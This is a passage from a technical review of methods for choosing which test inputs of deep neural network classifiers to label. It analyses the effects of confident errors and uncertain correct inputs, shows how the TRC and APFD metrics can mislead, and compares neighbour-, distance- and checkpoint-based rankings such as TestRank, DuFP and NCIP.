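Adding uncertain correct inputs lowered the mean TRC of the eight methods and random selection from 0.53 to 0.21. Without random selection, the mean fell from 0.57 to 0.22. The decline was statistically significant for every method except MCP, TestRank and random selection.

Maximum probability lost the most, at 86.85%. The study's abstract gives this figure right after a sentence about both kinds of input, so a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of confident errors. It applies only to uncertain correct inputs, and only to maximum probability.

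The thresholds explain why maximum probability did so badly. On the ten-class sets, a generated image that meets the conditions has a confidence of 0.5 or less. A natural fault with a confidence of 0.6 therefore ranks behind all 1,000 of these images, and the tester runs out of labels before reaching it. Only faults with a confidence below about 0.5 can rank among them. DeepGini probably kept slightly more of its faults because its score also depends on how widely the probability is spread. For example, a fault with the output (0.55, 0.225, 0.225) scores 0.596 and ranks above a generated image with the output (0.5, 0.49, 0.01), which scores 0.51, despite the fault's higher confidence.

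The loss would have been smaller with fewer added images. If $k$ correctly classified images rank ahead of all the original images, a tester with a budget of $b$ labels has $b - k$ left for the originals. Hu and colleagues chose $k = b$, the smallest number that can reduce the TRC to zero. With 200 added images instead of 1,000, at least 800 labels would have remained for the top of the original ranking, where faults are most common.

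A tester who labels 1,000 images and finds hardly any faults can at least see that the selection is poor and try another method.

### Confident errors leave the selection unchanged

DeepGini and maximum probability, the two best methods in the study, found none of the added confident errors. Random selection found about 9% of them, as expected when 1,000 of the 11,000 images are chosen at random for labeling.

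TestRank has a higher average, 14%, mostly because it found 87% of the confident errors for ResNet-20 on SVHN. It found between 0% and 20% for the other nine networks, an average of 6%, which is below random selection.

The fall in DeepGini's TRC from 0.69 to 0.45 suggests that it found fewer faults than before. Converting the TRC values to numbers of faults, as before, gives a different picture:

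| Test set and network | Original faults | Found before | Found after | TRC before | TRC after | Share of all faults found before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 113 | 107 | 110 | 0.95 | 0.11 | 95% | 10% |
| SVHN, ResNet-20 | 415 | 303 | 300 | 0.73 | 0.30 | 73% | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 861 | 465 | 460 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 54% | 25% |
| SVHN, LeNet-5 | 1,245 | 570 | 570 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 46% | 25% |
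| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 1,256 | 540 | 500 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 43% | 22% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 2,828 | 630 | 630 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 22% | 16% |

The counts are approximate because the published TRC values have only two decimal places. Within rounding, DeepGini found the same number of faults before and after, except for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. This is expected because DeepGini ranks inputs by uncertainty, so the confident errors fall below the cut-off and the tester labels the same images as before. The confident errors therefore cannot have caused the small drop for ResNet-20.

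Testers therefore can't see the harm that confident errors do. A tester who labels 1,000 MNIST images for LeNet-5 finds about 107 faults, whether 6 or 1,006 others remain.

DSA's result needs a different explanation. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, it originally found about 108 of the 113 faults. After Hu and colleagues added the confident errors, it found about 100 faults, but about 90 of these were added ones, so it missed nearly all of the original 108. DSA scores an input by comparing it with the training data, so adding images to the test set should not change the order of the images already there. The added errors used only about 90 of the 1,000 labels, which left enough to find nearly all the original faults. Hu and colleagues suggest that the new images changed the map of distances between test and training data, but this doesn't fit their definition of the score. An implementation error seems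 at least as likely.

### How the usual measures hide or exaggerate the problem

In the table above, the TRC falls by 0.84 for MNIST and doesn't change for CIFAR-100, although on both datasets DeepGini missed every added error and still found every fault it had found before. The results differ because the denominator of the TRC is the smaller of the number of faults and the budget.

For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the TRC's denominator was originally 113, the number of faults. Adding 1,000 errors raised the number of faults to 1,113, which exceeded the budget of 1,000, so the budget became the denominator. DeepGini still found 107 faults, but its TRC fell from $107/113 = 0.95$ to $107/1{,}000 = 0.11$. On CIFAR-100, the number of faults already exceeded the budget, so the denominator stayed at 1,000 and the TRC could not reflect any of the new errors.

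The number of added errors also determines how bad the result looks. If a method finds $F$ faults and none of the $k$ added errors, its new TRC is

$$TRC = \frac{F}{\min(b, M + k)}$$

For LeNet-5 on MNIST, adding 10 confident errors would give $107/123 = 0.87$, adding 113 would give $107/226 = 0.47$, and adding 1,000 gives 0.11. The ranking is equally unable to find confident errors in all three cases.

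The average percentage of faults detected (APFD) is more likely to hide the problem. Suppose a test set of 10,000 inputs contains 100 faults, of which a method ranks 90 first and 10 last. The positions of the first 90 add up to 4,095 and those of the last 10 to 99,955, so

$$APFD = 1 - \frac{4{,}095 + 99{,}955}{10{,}000 \times 100} + \frac{1}{20{,}000} = 0.896$$

The method scores about 0.9 even though it ranks a tenth of the faults too low for any tester to find. A tester who labels the first 100 inputs finds 90 of the 100 faults, but the next 9,890 labels reveal none. A ranking that spreads the 100 faults evenly over the first 2,080 inputs gets the same score. With that ranking, a tester finds only about 5 faults in the first 100 inputs but can find all 100 by labelling 2,080.

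If a new method moved the 10 hidden faults to around the middle of the list, APFD would rise to about 0.946, although a tester with a 10% budget would still miss all 10. But with confident errors as common as in Hu and colleagues' experiment, APFD would fall to about 0.14 for LeNet-5 on MNIST if the added errors all ranked last. The measure is misleading mainly when confident errors are a small share of the faults, as they probably are in most ordinary test sets.

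Some researchers also report results for only the first part of the ranking. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* divides the area under the curve of faults found by the area for a perfect ordering. For a small digit classifier, DeepGini scored 0.983 on the whole list but 0.706 on the first 500 inputs. For an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, the scores were 0.942 and 0.541. The digit classifier had about 113 faults, so a score of 0.706 means that a tester would have found 71 faults, averaged over all stopping points up to 500 inputs, compared with about 100 under a perfect ordering.

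The score for the first 500 inputs better reflects the experience of a tester with a small budget. It depends heavily on how many correctly classified inputs are near the top of the ranking, but it reveals very little about confident errors, because it is the same whether a missed fault is at position 600 or 9,999. To measure directly how badly a method misses confident errors, researchers need to count how many it finds and compare this with random selection, as in the last column of the first table.

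### What happens to retraining

Hu and colleagues measured the effect on retraining by splitting each test set into two halves. They selected and labelled images from one half, retrained the network for a few epochs on these images and the original training data, and measured the change in accuracy on the other half. The table gives the average change over the ten networks, in percentage points:

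| Selection method | Original images | With uncertain correct inputs | With confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | +4.04 | +0.29 | +2.29 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | +3.94 | +0.60 | +2.25 |
| Maximum probability | +3.91 | +0.40 | +2.28 |
| ATS | +2.74 | +0.90 | +2.12 |
| MCP | +2.58 | +0.90 | +2.06 |
| DSA | +2.32 | −1.30 | +0.32 |
| PRIMA | +1.72 | −1.91 | +0.85 |
| Random selection | +1.62 | −0.97 | +0.54 |
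| TestRank | +1.35 | −1.86 | +0.73 |

On the original images, uncertainty-based selection improved accuracy more than twice as much as random selection. This fits the large retraining gains Ma and colleagues reported.

With uncertain correct inputs, most of the benefit disappeared. Hu and colleagues report that accuracy fell in 55 of 80 cases, but 7 of the 55 falls in their detailed results are for random selection. The correct count is therefore 55 of 90 cases, or 48 of 80 for the eight methods alone. The largest fall was 5.02 points, for PRIMA with LeNet-5 on SVHN. With confident errors, accuracy rose in roughly 70 of the 80 cases. Hu and colleagues conclude that uncertain correct inputs harm retraining more than confident errors do.

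The test design may partly explain this conclusion, because the half used to measure accuracy also contains generated images. For a set that originally had 10,000 images, that half has about 5,500, including about 500 generated ones. By construction, the original network classified all of the uncertain correct inputs correctly, so retraining could only lower accuracy on them, not raise it. Many were also so close to a tie between two classes that a slight change to the network might alter the prediction. If all 500 predictions changed, accuracy would fall by 9.1 points.

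The results for random selection support this explanation, since only about 9% of the images it chose for retraining were generated ones. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, random selection raised accuracy by 0.78 points on the original images but lowered it by 1.66 points when the test set included uncertain correct inputs. Suppose retraining still corrected 0.78% of the 5,000 ordinary images, or 39 images. A net loss of 1.66% of 5,500 is 91 images, so about 130 of the 500 near-ties must have changed to a wrong class. That many could plausibly change even if the selected images were not harmful as training data. Testing the same retrained networks on ordinary images alone would show how much retraining really damaged them.

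Confident errors bias the result in the opposite direction. The original network was wrong on all 500 of those in the test half, so they could only increase the gain from retraining, by up to 9.1 points. But the gain for DeepGini fell from 4.04 points to 2.29. If retraining had corrected the same number of ordinary images and none of the confident errors, the gain would have been about 3.67 points, because the test half was larger. The actual gain was even lower, so retraining can't have corrected many confident errors. This is not surprising, because DeepGini had selected none for retraining. The extra shortfall on ordinary images has no obvious cause and may be chance, since the difference from retraining on original images was statistically significant only for DSA.

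Hu and colleagues recommend using out-of-distribution detection to find unusual candidate images before retraining. This could remove artificial images like theirs. It would be less useful for a clear photograph near the decision boundary, and removing such a photograph could be a mistake, since it may help correct the boundary.

### How much weight the experiment can bear

The generated images are a worst case by design. Weiss and Tonella objected that adversarial images make uncertainty scores look too good, because attacks tend to stop near the decision boundary. Hu and colleagues' algorithm makes the scores look too bad, because it changes each image until the network's confidence is misleading. The experiment then tests methods that mostly rely on that confidence, so maximum probability was almost certain to do badly. The experiment also can't show how often a tester would meet such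 images.

Confident errors also make up a far larger share of the faults in these test sets than in ordinary ones. For LeNet-5 on MNIST, the added confident errors made up 90% of all faults. In Gogulapati's ranking of the CIFAR-10 test images, only 43 of 708 errors, or 6%, were among the 7,000 images classified most confidently.

Some of the altered MNIST images may no longer match their original labels. Hu and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 0.5 on MNIST, compared with 0.05 on the other data sets. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a change of 0.5 is enough to turn both a white stroke and its black background the same grey. The algorithm changed contrast, brightness, blur and noise, so it probably didn't erase digits, but it could have made some hard to read. If a 4 is illegible, a network that classifies it as a 9 hasn't clearly made an error. Hu and colleagues say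 the limit preserves the meaning of the images, but they don't report having people check this. As they describe it, the algorithm also returns an image after 200 rounds even if none has met the conditions, and they don't report how often this happened.

Hu and colleagues report inconsistent original TRC values for two methods, MCP and TestRank. They give 0.47 for MCP and 0.25 for TestRank when reporting the effect of uncertain correct inputs, but 0.93 and 0.76 when reporting the effect of confident errors. The lower values match their detailed results for individual networks. They used the higher values to calculate that confident errors reduced TRC by 39.80% on average. With the lower values, the average reduction is about 26%, and TestRank's TRC rises instead of falling.

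MCP's results for CIFAR-100 are even harder to explain. Its TRC with DenseNet-121 was 0.15 on the original images and 0.61 after confident errors were added, though it found none of the added errors. These values would mean that it found about 150 of the original faults in the first test and about 610 in the second. Hu and colleagues attribute the low first value to the number of classes, because 100 classes create 9,900 boundary areas for only 1,000 labels, which makes the selection nearly random. Nearly random selection could not have produced the second value, so they may have used different versions of MCP in the two tests.

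The traffic-sign results contain a smaller mistake. DeepGini's TRC with LeNet-5 seems to rise from 0.63 to 0.79 after errors it cannot find are added. Dividing the same 796 faults by 1,000 instead of the actual budget of 1,263 would produce this increase. A similar correction explains the result for the other traffic-sign network.

All these figures come from the 2023 preprint. *Assessing the Robustness of Test Selection Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed version, published in a software engineering journal. Its abstract describes the same two weaknesses and repeats the 86.85% figure, so the main claim passed peer review. The inconsistencies do not affect the most important result, that DeepGini and maximum probability found no confident errors, because that result follows from how the two methods rank inputs.

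### Evidence from natural data

Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with naturally occurring inputs of both kinds. Doing so would require a large labelled dataset, because an accurate network makes few highly confident errors.

Zhang and colleagues provide the closest evidence. In some of their tests, half of the inputs came from a different natural source than the training data, such as another collection of handwritten characters or of Android apps. In others, half were apps from later years. They counted the faults in each selection, which averaged 125 inputs over their four budgets. They also retrained the networks on the selected inputs and measured the change in accuracy on the rest of the test set. The table compares Gini impurity with random selection:

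| Test data | Faults found, random | Faults found, Gini | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with digits from EMNIST | 9.5 | 69.0 | +5.97 | +5.34 |
| Android apps with apps from Drebin | 14.25 | 57.25 | +8.81 | +5.71 |
| Android apps with apps from 2019 | 5.25 | 46.5 | +0.76 | +0.32 |

Gini impurity found four to nine times as many faults as random selection, so uncertainty remains a useful guide on natural data that differ from the training data. Inputs that were uncertain but correctly classified still used up 45% to 63% of the labels. The waste is similar for ordinary film reviews, where Gini selected 59.75 to 68.5 faults per 125 labels, depending on the network. With only two classes, a calibrated network is wrong on at most half its predictions at any confidence level, so even an excellent ranking would do little better. The losses were much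 greater in Hu and colleagues' experiment, where generated images filled nearly the whole budget.

The study doesn't count confident errors, so it can't show how many faults were far down the ranking and how many were just below the cut-off.

The retraining results are less favourable to uncertainty-based selection. Random selection improved accuracy more than Gini in at least 15 of the 22 classification tests, although many of the differences were small. This seems to contradict the results on Hu and colleagues' original images, where DeepGini was clearly better than random selection. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of at most 200 inputs, which may explain part of the difference.

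Their way of measuring accuracy also puts fault-finding methods at a disadvantage. They remove the selected inputs before testing the retrained network, so a method that selects many faults leaves fewer errors to correct. On MNIST with EMNIST digits, the error rate on the remaining inputs is about 7.2% after random selection and 6.6% after selection by Gini. Retraining then raised accuracy by 5.97 points with random selection and 5.34 with Gini, which are nearly equal shares of the possible improvement (82% and 81%). On the Drebin apps, however, random selection did much better even though removing the selected faults hardly changes the error rate.

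A selection with even more faults can make retraining worse, so the number of faults found is a poor measure of how useful a selection is for retraining. DSA found far more faults than Gini in most of these tests, unlike in Hu and colleagues' study. On the apps from 2019, every input it selected was misclassified, but retraining on them reduced accuracy by 27.90 points. Zhang and colleagues had found that, for Android apps, retraining on the selected inputs alone usually worked better than including the original training data. If they did this here, the network trained only on inputs it had misclassified and probably forgot much of what it had learned about ordinary apps. DSA also lowered accuracy on three of the four networks for ordinary film reviews, and on the fourth it raised accuracy less than random selection did.

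Confidence-based methods also give weaker results on graph neural networks, even without generated inputs. These networks classify items connected to one another, such as papers linked by citations. *Towards Exploring the Limitations of Test Selection Techniques on Graph Neural Networks* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2024) compares 22 selection approaches on seven data sets and eight types of network. Confidence-based methods were less effective at finding misclassified inputs than they had been for other neural networks, and only slightly better than random selection at choosing retraining data. One relevant difference is that a graph network uses information from an item's neighbours to classify it, so the test inputs are not independent of one another.

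## Rankings that use more than the model's output

A ranking needs evidence beyond the softmax vector to separate a misclassified input from a correctly classified one with the same vector. Researchers have tried using the network's results on similar inputs, the input's position among the training data, and the stability of the prediction when the network or the input changes. They have also tried selecting more varied inputs. Each of these methods can move a confident error up the ranking only if the error differs from correct predictions in the evidence the method uses.

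### Known results on similar inputs

TestRank, the method of Li and colleagues, assumes that a network is likely to misclassify an input if it has misclassified similar ones. It needs a collection of test images that people have already labelled, and it works in four steps:

1. A separate image model learns, without labels, to turn every image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, so that similar images have similar vectors.
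2. TestRank connects each unlabelled image to the 100 labelled images with the most similar vectors.
3. A graph neural network learns from these connections to predict whether the tested network classifies an image correctly.
4. A small classifier combines the graph network's features with the tested network's raw outputs and estimates the probability that each unlabelled image is a fault.

Suppose labellers have already found several images in which the classifier from the earlier example mistook a white dog for a cat. TestRank can then give other images of white dogs a high probability of being misclassified, even when the network is confident in its predictions.

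Li and colleagues tested three networks on each of three image sets. They trained model A on a random sample of the training images, and models B and C on samples in which some classes were rarer than others. The table shows the average TRC, in percent, over budgets up to the number of faults. The "neighbours only" column is for a ranking that does not use the tested network's outputs.

| Test set and model | Random | DeepGini | Neighbours only | TestRank |
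|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, A | 30.2 | 67.5 | 51.4 | 76.6 |
| CIFAR-10, B | 34.2 | 67.8 | 58.9 | 87.9 |
| CIFAR-10, C | 34.3 | 71.2 | 75.3 | 85.5 |
| SVHN, A | 10.2 | 63.5 | 44.2 | 66.1 |
| SVHN, B | 11.9 | 63.9 | 51.3 | 76.4 |
| SVHN, C | 23.4 | 81.7 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| STL-10, A | 39.3 | 69.7 | 60.1 | 79.0 |
| STL-10, B | 42.6 | 72.9 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| STL-10, C | 46.1 | 73.3 | 79.6 | 88.7 |

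TestRank beat DeepGini by an average of 7 points for model A and 14 points for models B and C. Li and colleagues inspected the faults of a model C by hand and found many in two classes with too little training data. A tester who knew which classes lacked data could probably have got part of this gain without TestRank's graph.

The comparison also doesn't count the earlier labels that TestRank used, which numbered 8,000 for CIFAR-10, 10,000 for SVHN and 1,500 for STL-10. CIFAR-10 model A misclassifies about 30% of its inputs, so labeling 8,000 randomly chosen inputs would already reveal about 2,400 faults. Labels left over from earlier testing take no extra work, but if the tester has to collect them for TestRank, DeepGini should get the same number of additional labels.

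Much of TestRank's advantage comes from the separate image model. When Li and colleagues replaced that model's features with the tested network's own, on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, the average TRC fell for all six networks they tested. The average fall was 9.3 points, though they report 6.23 because they divide the total by nine networks instead of six. On two of the six, TestRank then did worse than DeepGini. The fall makes sense because a network that is confident that a 9 is a 4 has probably given it features much like those of a 4, so the 9's neighbours would be real 4s that the network classified correctly.

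Bao, Sha and colleagues, in *In Defense of Simple Techniques for Neural Network Test Case Selection* (2023), argue that a much simpler use of neighbours works about as well. Their method, nearest neighbour smoothing, needs no labels and no second classifier. It averages the network's output for an input with its outputs for the $k$ most similar test inputs, $N_k(x)$:

$$\tilde{p}(x) = \alpha\, p(x) + (1-\alpha)\, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{t \in N_k(x)} p(t)$$

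The tester then computes Gini impurity or another uncertainty score from $\tilde{p}$ instead of $p$. Bao and colleagues set $k = 10$ and $\alpha = 0.5$.

One of their examples is a photograph of a horse that a network classifies as a bird with 99% confidence. The neighbours they show are all horses that the network classifies correctly with at least 99% confidence. If the remaining probability in each case goes to the other class, horse or bird, the smoothed output is about (0.5, 0.5). The Gini impurity then rises from 0.02 to 0.5, which moves the confident error near the top of the ranking.

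Smoothing can also move uncertain but correctly classified inputs down the ranking. The same network classifies a photograph of an aeroplane correctly with only 32% confidence, but its confidence for the photograph's five neighbours averages 98%. Smoothing over these neighbours raises the confidence for the photograph to 65%.

Smoothing and TestRank should therefore find different confident errors. If the network confidently classifies all white dogs as cats, smoothing will probably miss the errors, because a white dog's neighbours are mostly other white dogs that are also confidently misclassified. TestRank can find these errors if some of the white dogs already have labels. The misclassified horse is harder for TestRank, because the network classified all its neighbours correctly. TestRank's final classifier could still learn that a bird prediction is suspicious when the neighbours are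 horses, but it would need enough labelled examples of such isolated errors.

Bao and colleagues compared the methods on 15 networks, using the same three image sets plus MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Some version of smoothing had the highest APFD on 12 networks, and TestRank had the highest on the other 3. This count favors smoothing because it takes the best of eight versions for each network. However, a single version, which uses maximum probability and a separate image model, beats TestRank on 11 of the 15. For CIFAR-10 model A, converting APFD to AUROC gives 0.80 for DeepGini, 0.85 for TestRank and 0.89 for this version of smoothing.

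TestRank's three wins were all for models B and C, which fits the idea that it is better at finding groups of related errors. It did worse than plain DeepGini on 4 of the 15 networks, including two for MNIST.

Smoothing did less well in later comparisons. It scored below DeepGini on five of six unaltered test sets in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, and the two were nearly equal on average in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*. Bao and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks were only 66% to 70% accurate because they were trained on 20,000 images. A separate image model may help most when the tested network is weak.

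### Position among the training data

Distance-based surprise adequacy, or DSA, compares an input with the training examples that the network has already learned from. It uses the activations of one of the network's inner layers as the feature vector. Let $x_a$ be the nearest training example in the class that the network predicts for $x$, and let $x_b$ be the training example from any other class that is nearest to $x_a$. Then

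$$DSA(x) = \frac{\text{distance from } x \text{ to } x_a}{\text{distance from } x_a \text{ to } x_b}$$

If the next class is 4 away, an input at a distance of 2 from its predicted class scores 0.5, while an input at a distance of 6 scores 1.5 and ranks as more suspicious.

DSA can therefore rank an unusual input high even when the network is confident about it, but this rarely makes up for its weaker ranking of other inputs. DSA did worse than DeepGini on all nine of Li and colleagues' networks and on all 15 of Bao and colleagues' unaltered test sets. On adversarial images, however, at least one surprise measure beat both plain uncertainty and smoothing for 10 of the 15 networks. Bao and colleagues think this is because surprise measures how new an input is, which helps to recognize altered images but not mistakes on images like the training data.

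DATIS, a more recent method, ranks inputs by whether the training examples around them support the predicted class, then removes near-duplicates from the selection. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* tested only the ranking step. On DBPedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 classes, DATIS had an APFD of 95.7%, which no other method exceeded, compared with 90.7% for DeepGini. When the texts contained typing errors and other corruptions, DATIS fell to 77.7%, below DeepGini's 80.7%.

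DuFP, the method that *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* proposes, combines an input's relative closeness to different classes with its absolute distance from the predicted class. It starts by estimating how densely the training examples of each class $c$ surround the input's feature vector $z$:

$$\hat{f}(z \mid c) = \frac{\eta}{V_d\, r_c(z)^d}$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The radius $r_c(z)$ is the distance from $z$ needed to include a fixed share $\eta$ of the training examples in class $c$, so a small radius means a high density. On Fashion-MNIST, which has 6,000 training images per class, the radius is roughly the distance to the seventh-nearest training image in the class.

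Multiplying each density by the class's share of the training data, $\pi_c$, and rescaling so that the results add up to 1 gives an estimated probability for each class, $\hat{P}(c \mid z)$. If $\hat{c}$ is the class that the network predicts and $c^*$ is the most probable other class, the two scores are

$$s_{\text{amb}} = \frac{\hat{P}(c^* \mid z)}{\hat{P}(\hat{c} \mid z)}, \qquad s_{\text{atyp}} = \frac{1}{\hat{f}(z \mid \hat{c})}$$

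The ambiguity score is high when another class is about as close as the predicted one, or closer. The atypicality score is high when the predicted class has few training examples nearby. DuFP takes the logarithm of each, rescales it so that the lowest value in the test set becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, and adds them with unequal weights:

$$s = (1-\lambda)\, \tilde{s}_{\text{amb}} + \lambda\, \tilde{s}_{\text{atyp}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.2$$

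When all classes have the same number of training examples, the formulas become much simpler. Substituting the density gives

$$\ln s_{\text{amb}} = d \ln \frac{r_{\hat{c}}}{r_{c^*}}, \qquad \ln s_{\text{atyp}} = d \ln r_{\hat{c}} + \text{constant}$$

The rescaling removes both $d$ and the constant, so DuFP's ranking depends only on two distances, one to the predicted class and one to its nearest rival. The ambiguity part is then close to DSA in spirit, though it measures both distances from the input itself. Suppose a test set consists of just four inputs:

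| Input | Distance to predicted class | Distance to rival class | Ambiguity | Atypicality | DuFP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between two classes | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Far from both | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Close to both | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Deep inside the predicted class | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second and third inputs have the same ratio of distances and therefore the same ambiguity. The atypicality score ranks the second input first because it is less like anything in the training data.

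DuFP had the best APFD in 14 of 18 cases and the second best in the other four. The cases were six test sets, each in an unaltered, a corrupted and an adversarial version. The table compares DuFP on the unaltered sets with the best of the four scores that use only the network's output. The AUROC values are converted from APFD.

| Test set | APFD, best output score | APFD, DuFP | AUROC, best output score | AUROC, DuFP |
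|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.9% | 87.5% | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.8% | 78.8% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| SVHN | 88.8% | 90.9% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| ImageNet-100 | 87.0% | 87.4% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| AGNews, news articles | 85.1% | 86.3% | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| DBPedia | 90.8% | 95.6% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

The gain is consistent but mostly small. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* reports that DuFP improved on DeepGini by an average of 5.9% across the 18 cases. About two thirds of that gain comes from the adversarial versions of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, where the improvements were 29%, 12% and 31%. The other 15 cases average 2.2%.

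Those three adversarial sets probably contain many confident errors. DeepGini's APFD on them was between 49.6% and 51.6%, no better than a random order. Uncertainty scores usually do well on attacks that stop at the decision boundary, but some of the attacks in these sets take a fixed number of steps and can move an image well past it. DuFP reached 66.8%, 55.6% and 65.8%, so it must have found unusual features in many of the altered images. Distance from the training data can reveal an attack that changes the features as well as the output, but an input that is misclassified naturally may not have unusual features.

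DBPedia provides better evidence about natural errors. The network misclassified only about 680 of the 70,000 entries. Multiplying the number of entries by one minus the APFD gives the average position of these faults in a ranking, which was about 6,530 for DeepGini and about 3,080 for DuFP. An improvement this large must include some faults that DeepGini had ranked very low. However, the averages do not show how many of those faults DuFP ranked high enough to be found by a tester who can check only a few entries, because moving a few faults from position 60,000 to 20,000 would also lower the average.

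On ImageNet-100, DuFP hardly helped. It also needed a much lower weight for atypicality, $\lambda = 0.01$, which *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* attributes to having many classes with few training examples each. The network was an image transformer, the type on which Shin and Kim found some distance measures no better than random. In most of the other cases, results were best when $\lambda$ was small but not zero, so atypicality is a useful correction to ambiguity, which provides most of the information.

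DuFP needs access to the network's features and training data. It also takes longer than DeepGini, although its 13 seconds for Fashion-MNIST and 19 minutes for DBPedia are short compared with labelling time.

### Stability when the network or the input changes

If small changes to a network or an input alter a prediction, the prediction is probably less reliable. Monte Carlo dropout uses this idea by changing the network. PRIMA makes many altered copies, called mutants, of the network and the input, and records how the predictions change. A second model, trained on labelled examples, turns these changes into a ranking. CertPri instead measures how well each prediction withstands adversarial changes to the input.

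These methods can detect a confident error if a small change is enough to alter the prediction. An adversarial image, for example, may be misclassified with a confidence of 0.99 but be so close to the right class that altering a few pixels corrects the prediction. Consistent with this, PRIMA was the best method on the adversarial CIFAR-10 images in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, slightly ahead of DuFP. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 images, however, its APFD was 70.0%, well below DeepGini's 77.2%. PRIMA took between 32 and 71 minutes to rank each of the three image sets it could run on, while DeepGini took less than a tenth of a second.

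NCIP, the method proposed in *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability*, uses training checkpoints as its altered networks. Checkpoints are copies of the network's weights that developers often save at different points during training. If the prediction for an input has kept changing from one checkpoint to another, NCIP treats the final prediction as less reliable, regardless of its confidence.

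The name refers to neural collapse, a pattern that appears late in the training of many classifiers. The features of each class gather tightly around their average, and the averages of the different classes spread out evenly. NCIP measures how even the arrangement is at each checkpoint by comparing the final layer's weight vectors for each pair of classes, $w_j$ and $w_k$:

$$\sigma_{\cos} = \operatorname{std}_{j \neq k} \left( \frac{w_j \cdot w_k}{\lVert w_j \rVert \, \lVert w_k \rVert} \right)$$

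A low value means that the classes are at nearly equal angles to each other. NCIP sets aside the first tenth of the checkpoints and keeps the last checkpoint. It then repeatedly adds the checkpoint whose $\sigma_{\cos}$ differs most from those of the checkpoints already chosen, until the set $S$ has 30 checkpoints. This deliberately includes different stages of training, rather than only the checkpoints closest to neural collapse.

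For each input, NCIP compares the output at each selected checkpoint with the final output. Let $q_{m,i}$ be the probability that checkpoint $m$ gives to class $i$, and $p_i$ the probability that the final network gives to it. Half the sum of the absolute differences is the total variation distance between the two outputs, $\delta_m$, and NCIP averages this distance over the checkpoints in $S$:

$$\delta_m = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |q_{m,i} - p_i|, \qquad TVD = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{m \in S} \delta_m$$

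TVD is 0 if every checkpoint gives the same output and approaches 1 if nearly all of them are confident in a different class from the final network. NCIP then adds the final network's margin, subtracted from 1 so that a high value means high uncertainty:

$$NCIP(x) = z\big(TVD(x)\big) + z\big(1 - (p_{(1)}(x) - p_{(2)}(x))\big)$$

The function $z$ subtracts the test set's average and divides by its standard deviation, which puts the two parts on the same scale.

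Take a two-class network with two earlier checkpoints and the final one. Assume that TVD has an average of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.10 over the whole test set, and that one minus the margin has an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.20. Three inputs then get these scores:

| Input | Probability of the final predicted class at each checkpoint | TVD | 1 − margin | NCIP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
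| Uncertain throughout | 0.55, 0.55, 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 | −0.5 + 4.0 = 3.5 |
| Confident only at the end | 0.19, 0.49, 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.02 | 3.8 − 0.4 = 3.4 |
| Confident throughout | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9 |

The second and third inputs have the same final output, so every single-pass uncertainty score ranks them equally. NCIP scores the second input almost the same as an input near the decision boundary. It can therefore find a high-confidence error if the network previously classified the input differently.

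NCIP's advantage might therefore grow as a network becomes overconfident late in training, because the earlier checkpoints still show where it once hesitated.

NCIP had the best score on 13 of 14 combinations of data and network, measured by the area under the curve of faults found relative to a perfect ordering. Averaged over the 14, the results are:

| Ranking | Average score |
|---|---|
| DeepGini | 0.883 |
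| TVD alone | 0.885 |
| TVD with margin | 0.888 |
| TVD with selected checkpoints | 0.903 |
| NCIP, with all three parts | 0.909 |

Variation between checkpoints by itself does no better than DeepGini. Most of NCIP's gain comes from choosing which checkpoints to compare. The gain is also concentrated in two of the text classifiers, both transformers. NCIP raised the score from 0.725 to 0.844 on film reviews and from 0.828 to 0.898 on news articles, but by an average of only about 0.015 on the other 12 combinations. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* doesn't explain the difference. The film review transformer was only 75% accurate after 100 rounds of training, so some of its earlier checkpoints may have been better than the final one, in which case disagreement with them would reveal many of the final model's mistakes.

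NCIP's advantage over DeepGini is larger when the tester has a small budget. For the first 500 inputs, NCIP's score averaged 0.701 over the 14 combinations, compared with 0.647 for DeepGini. The largest gain was for a convolutional network on film reviews, where NCIP scored 0.704 and DeepGini 0.496. NCIP also found slightly more varied faults. With a budget of 5% on CIFAR-100, it revealed 374 different pairs of true and predicted class for one network, compared with 360 for DeepGini.

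On adversarial images, NCIP scored 0.937 on average and DeepGini 0.895. Adversarial images are probably easier to find than natural confident errors, because the attacks target the final network and an image that fools it may not fool its earlier checkpoints. TDPR scored highest, at 0.946. Like NCIP, it follows each input's predictions through training, but it needs labelled examples to learn which patterns indicate a fault.

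The quality of the ranking depends heavily on the source of the variation. In the same tests, dropout scored 0.487 for a 50-layer network on CIFAR-100, below a random order (0.560), while NCIP scored 0.902. However, NCIP needs saved checkpoints, so it usually can't be used on a network bought from another company.

### Varied selections and filtered noise

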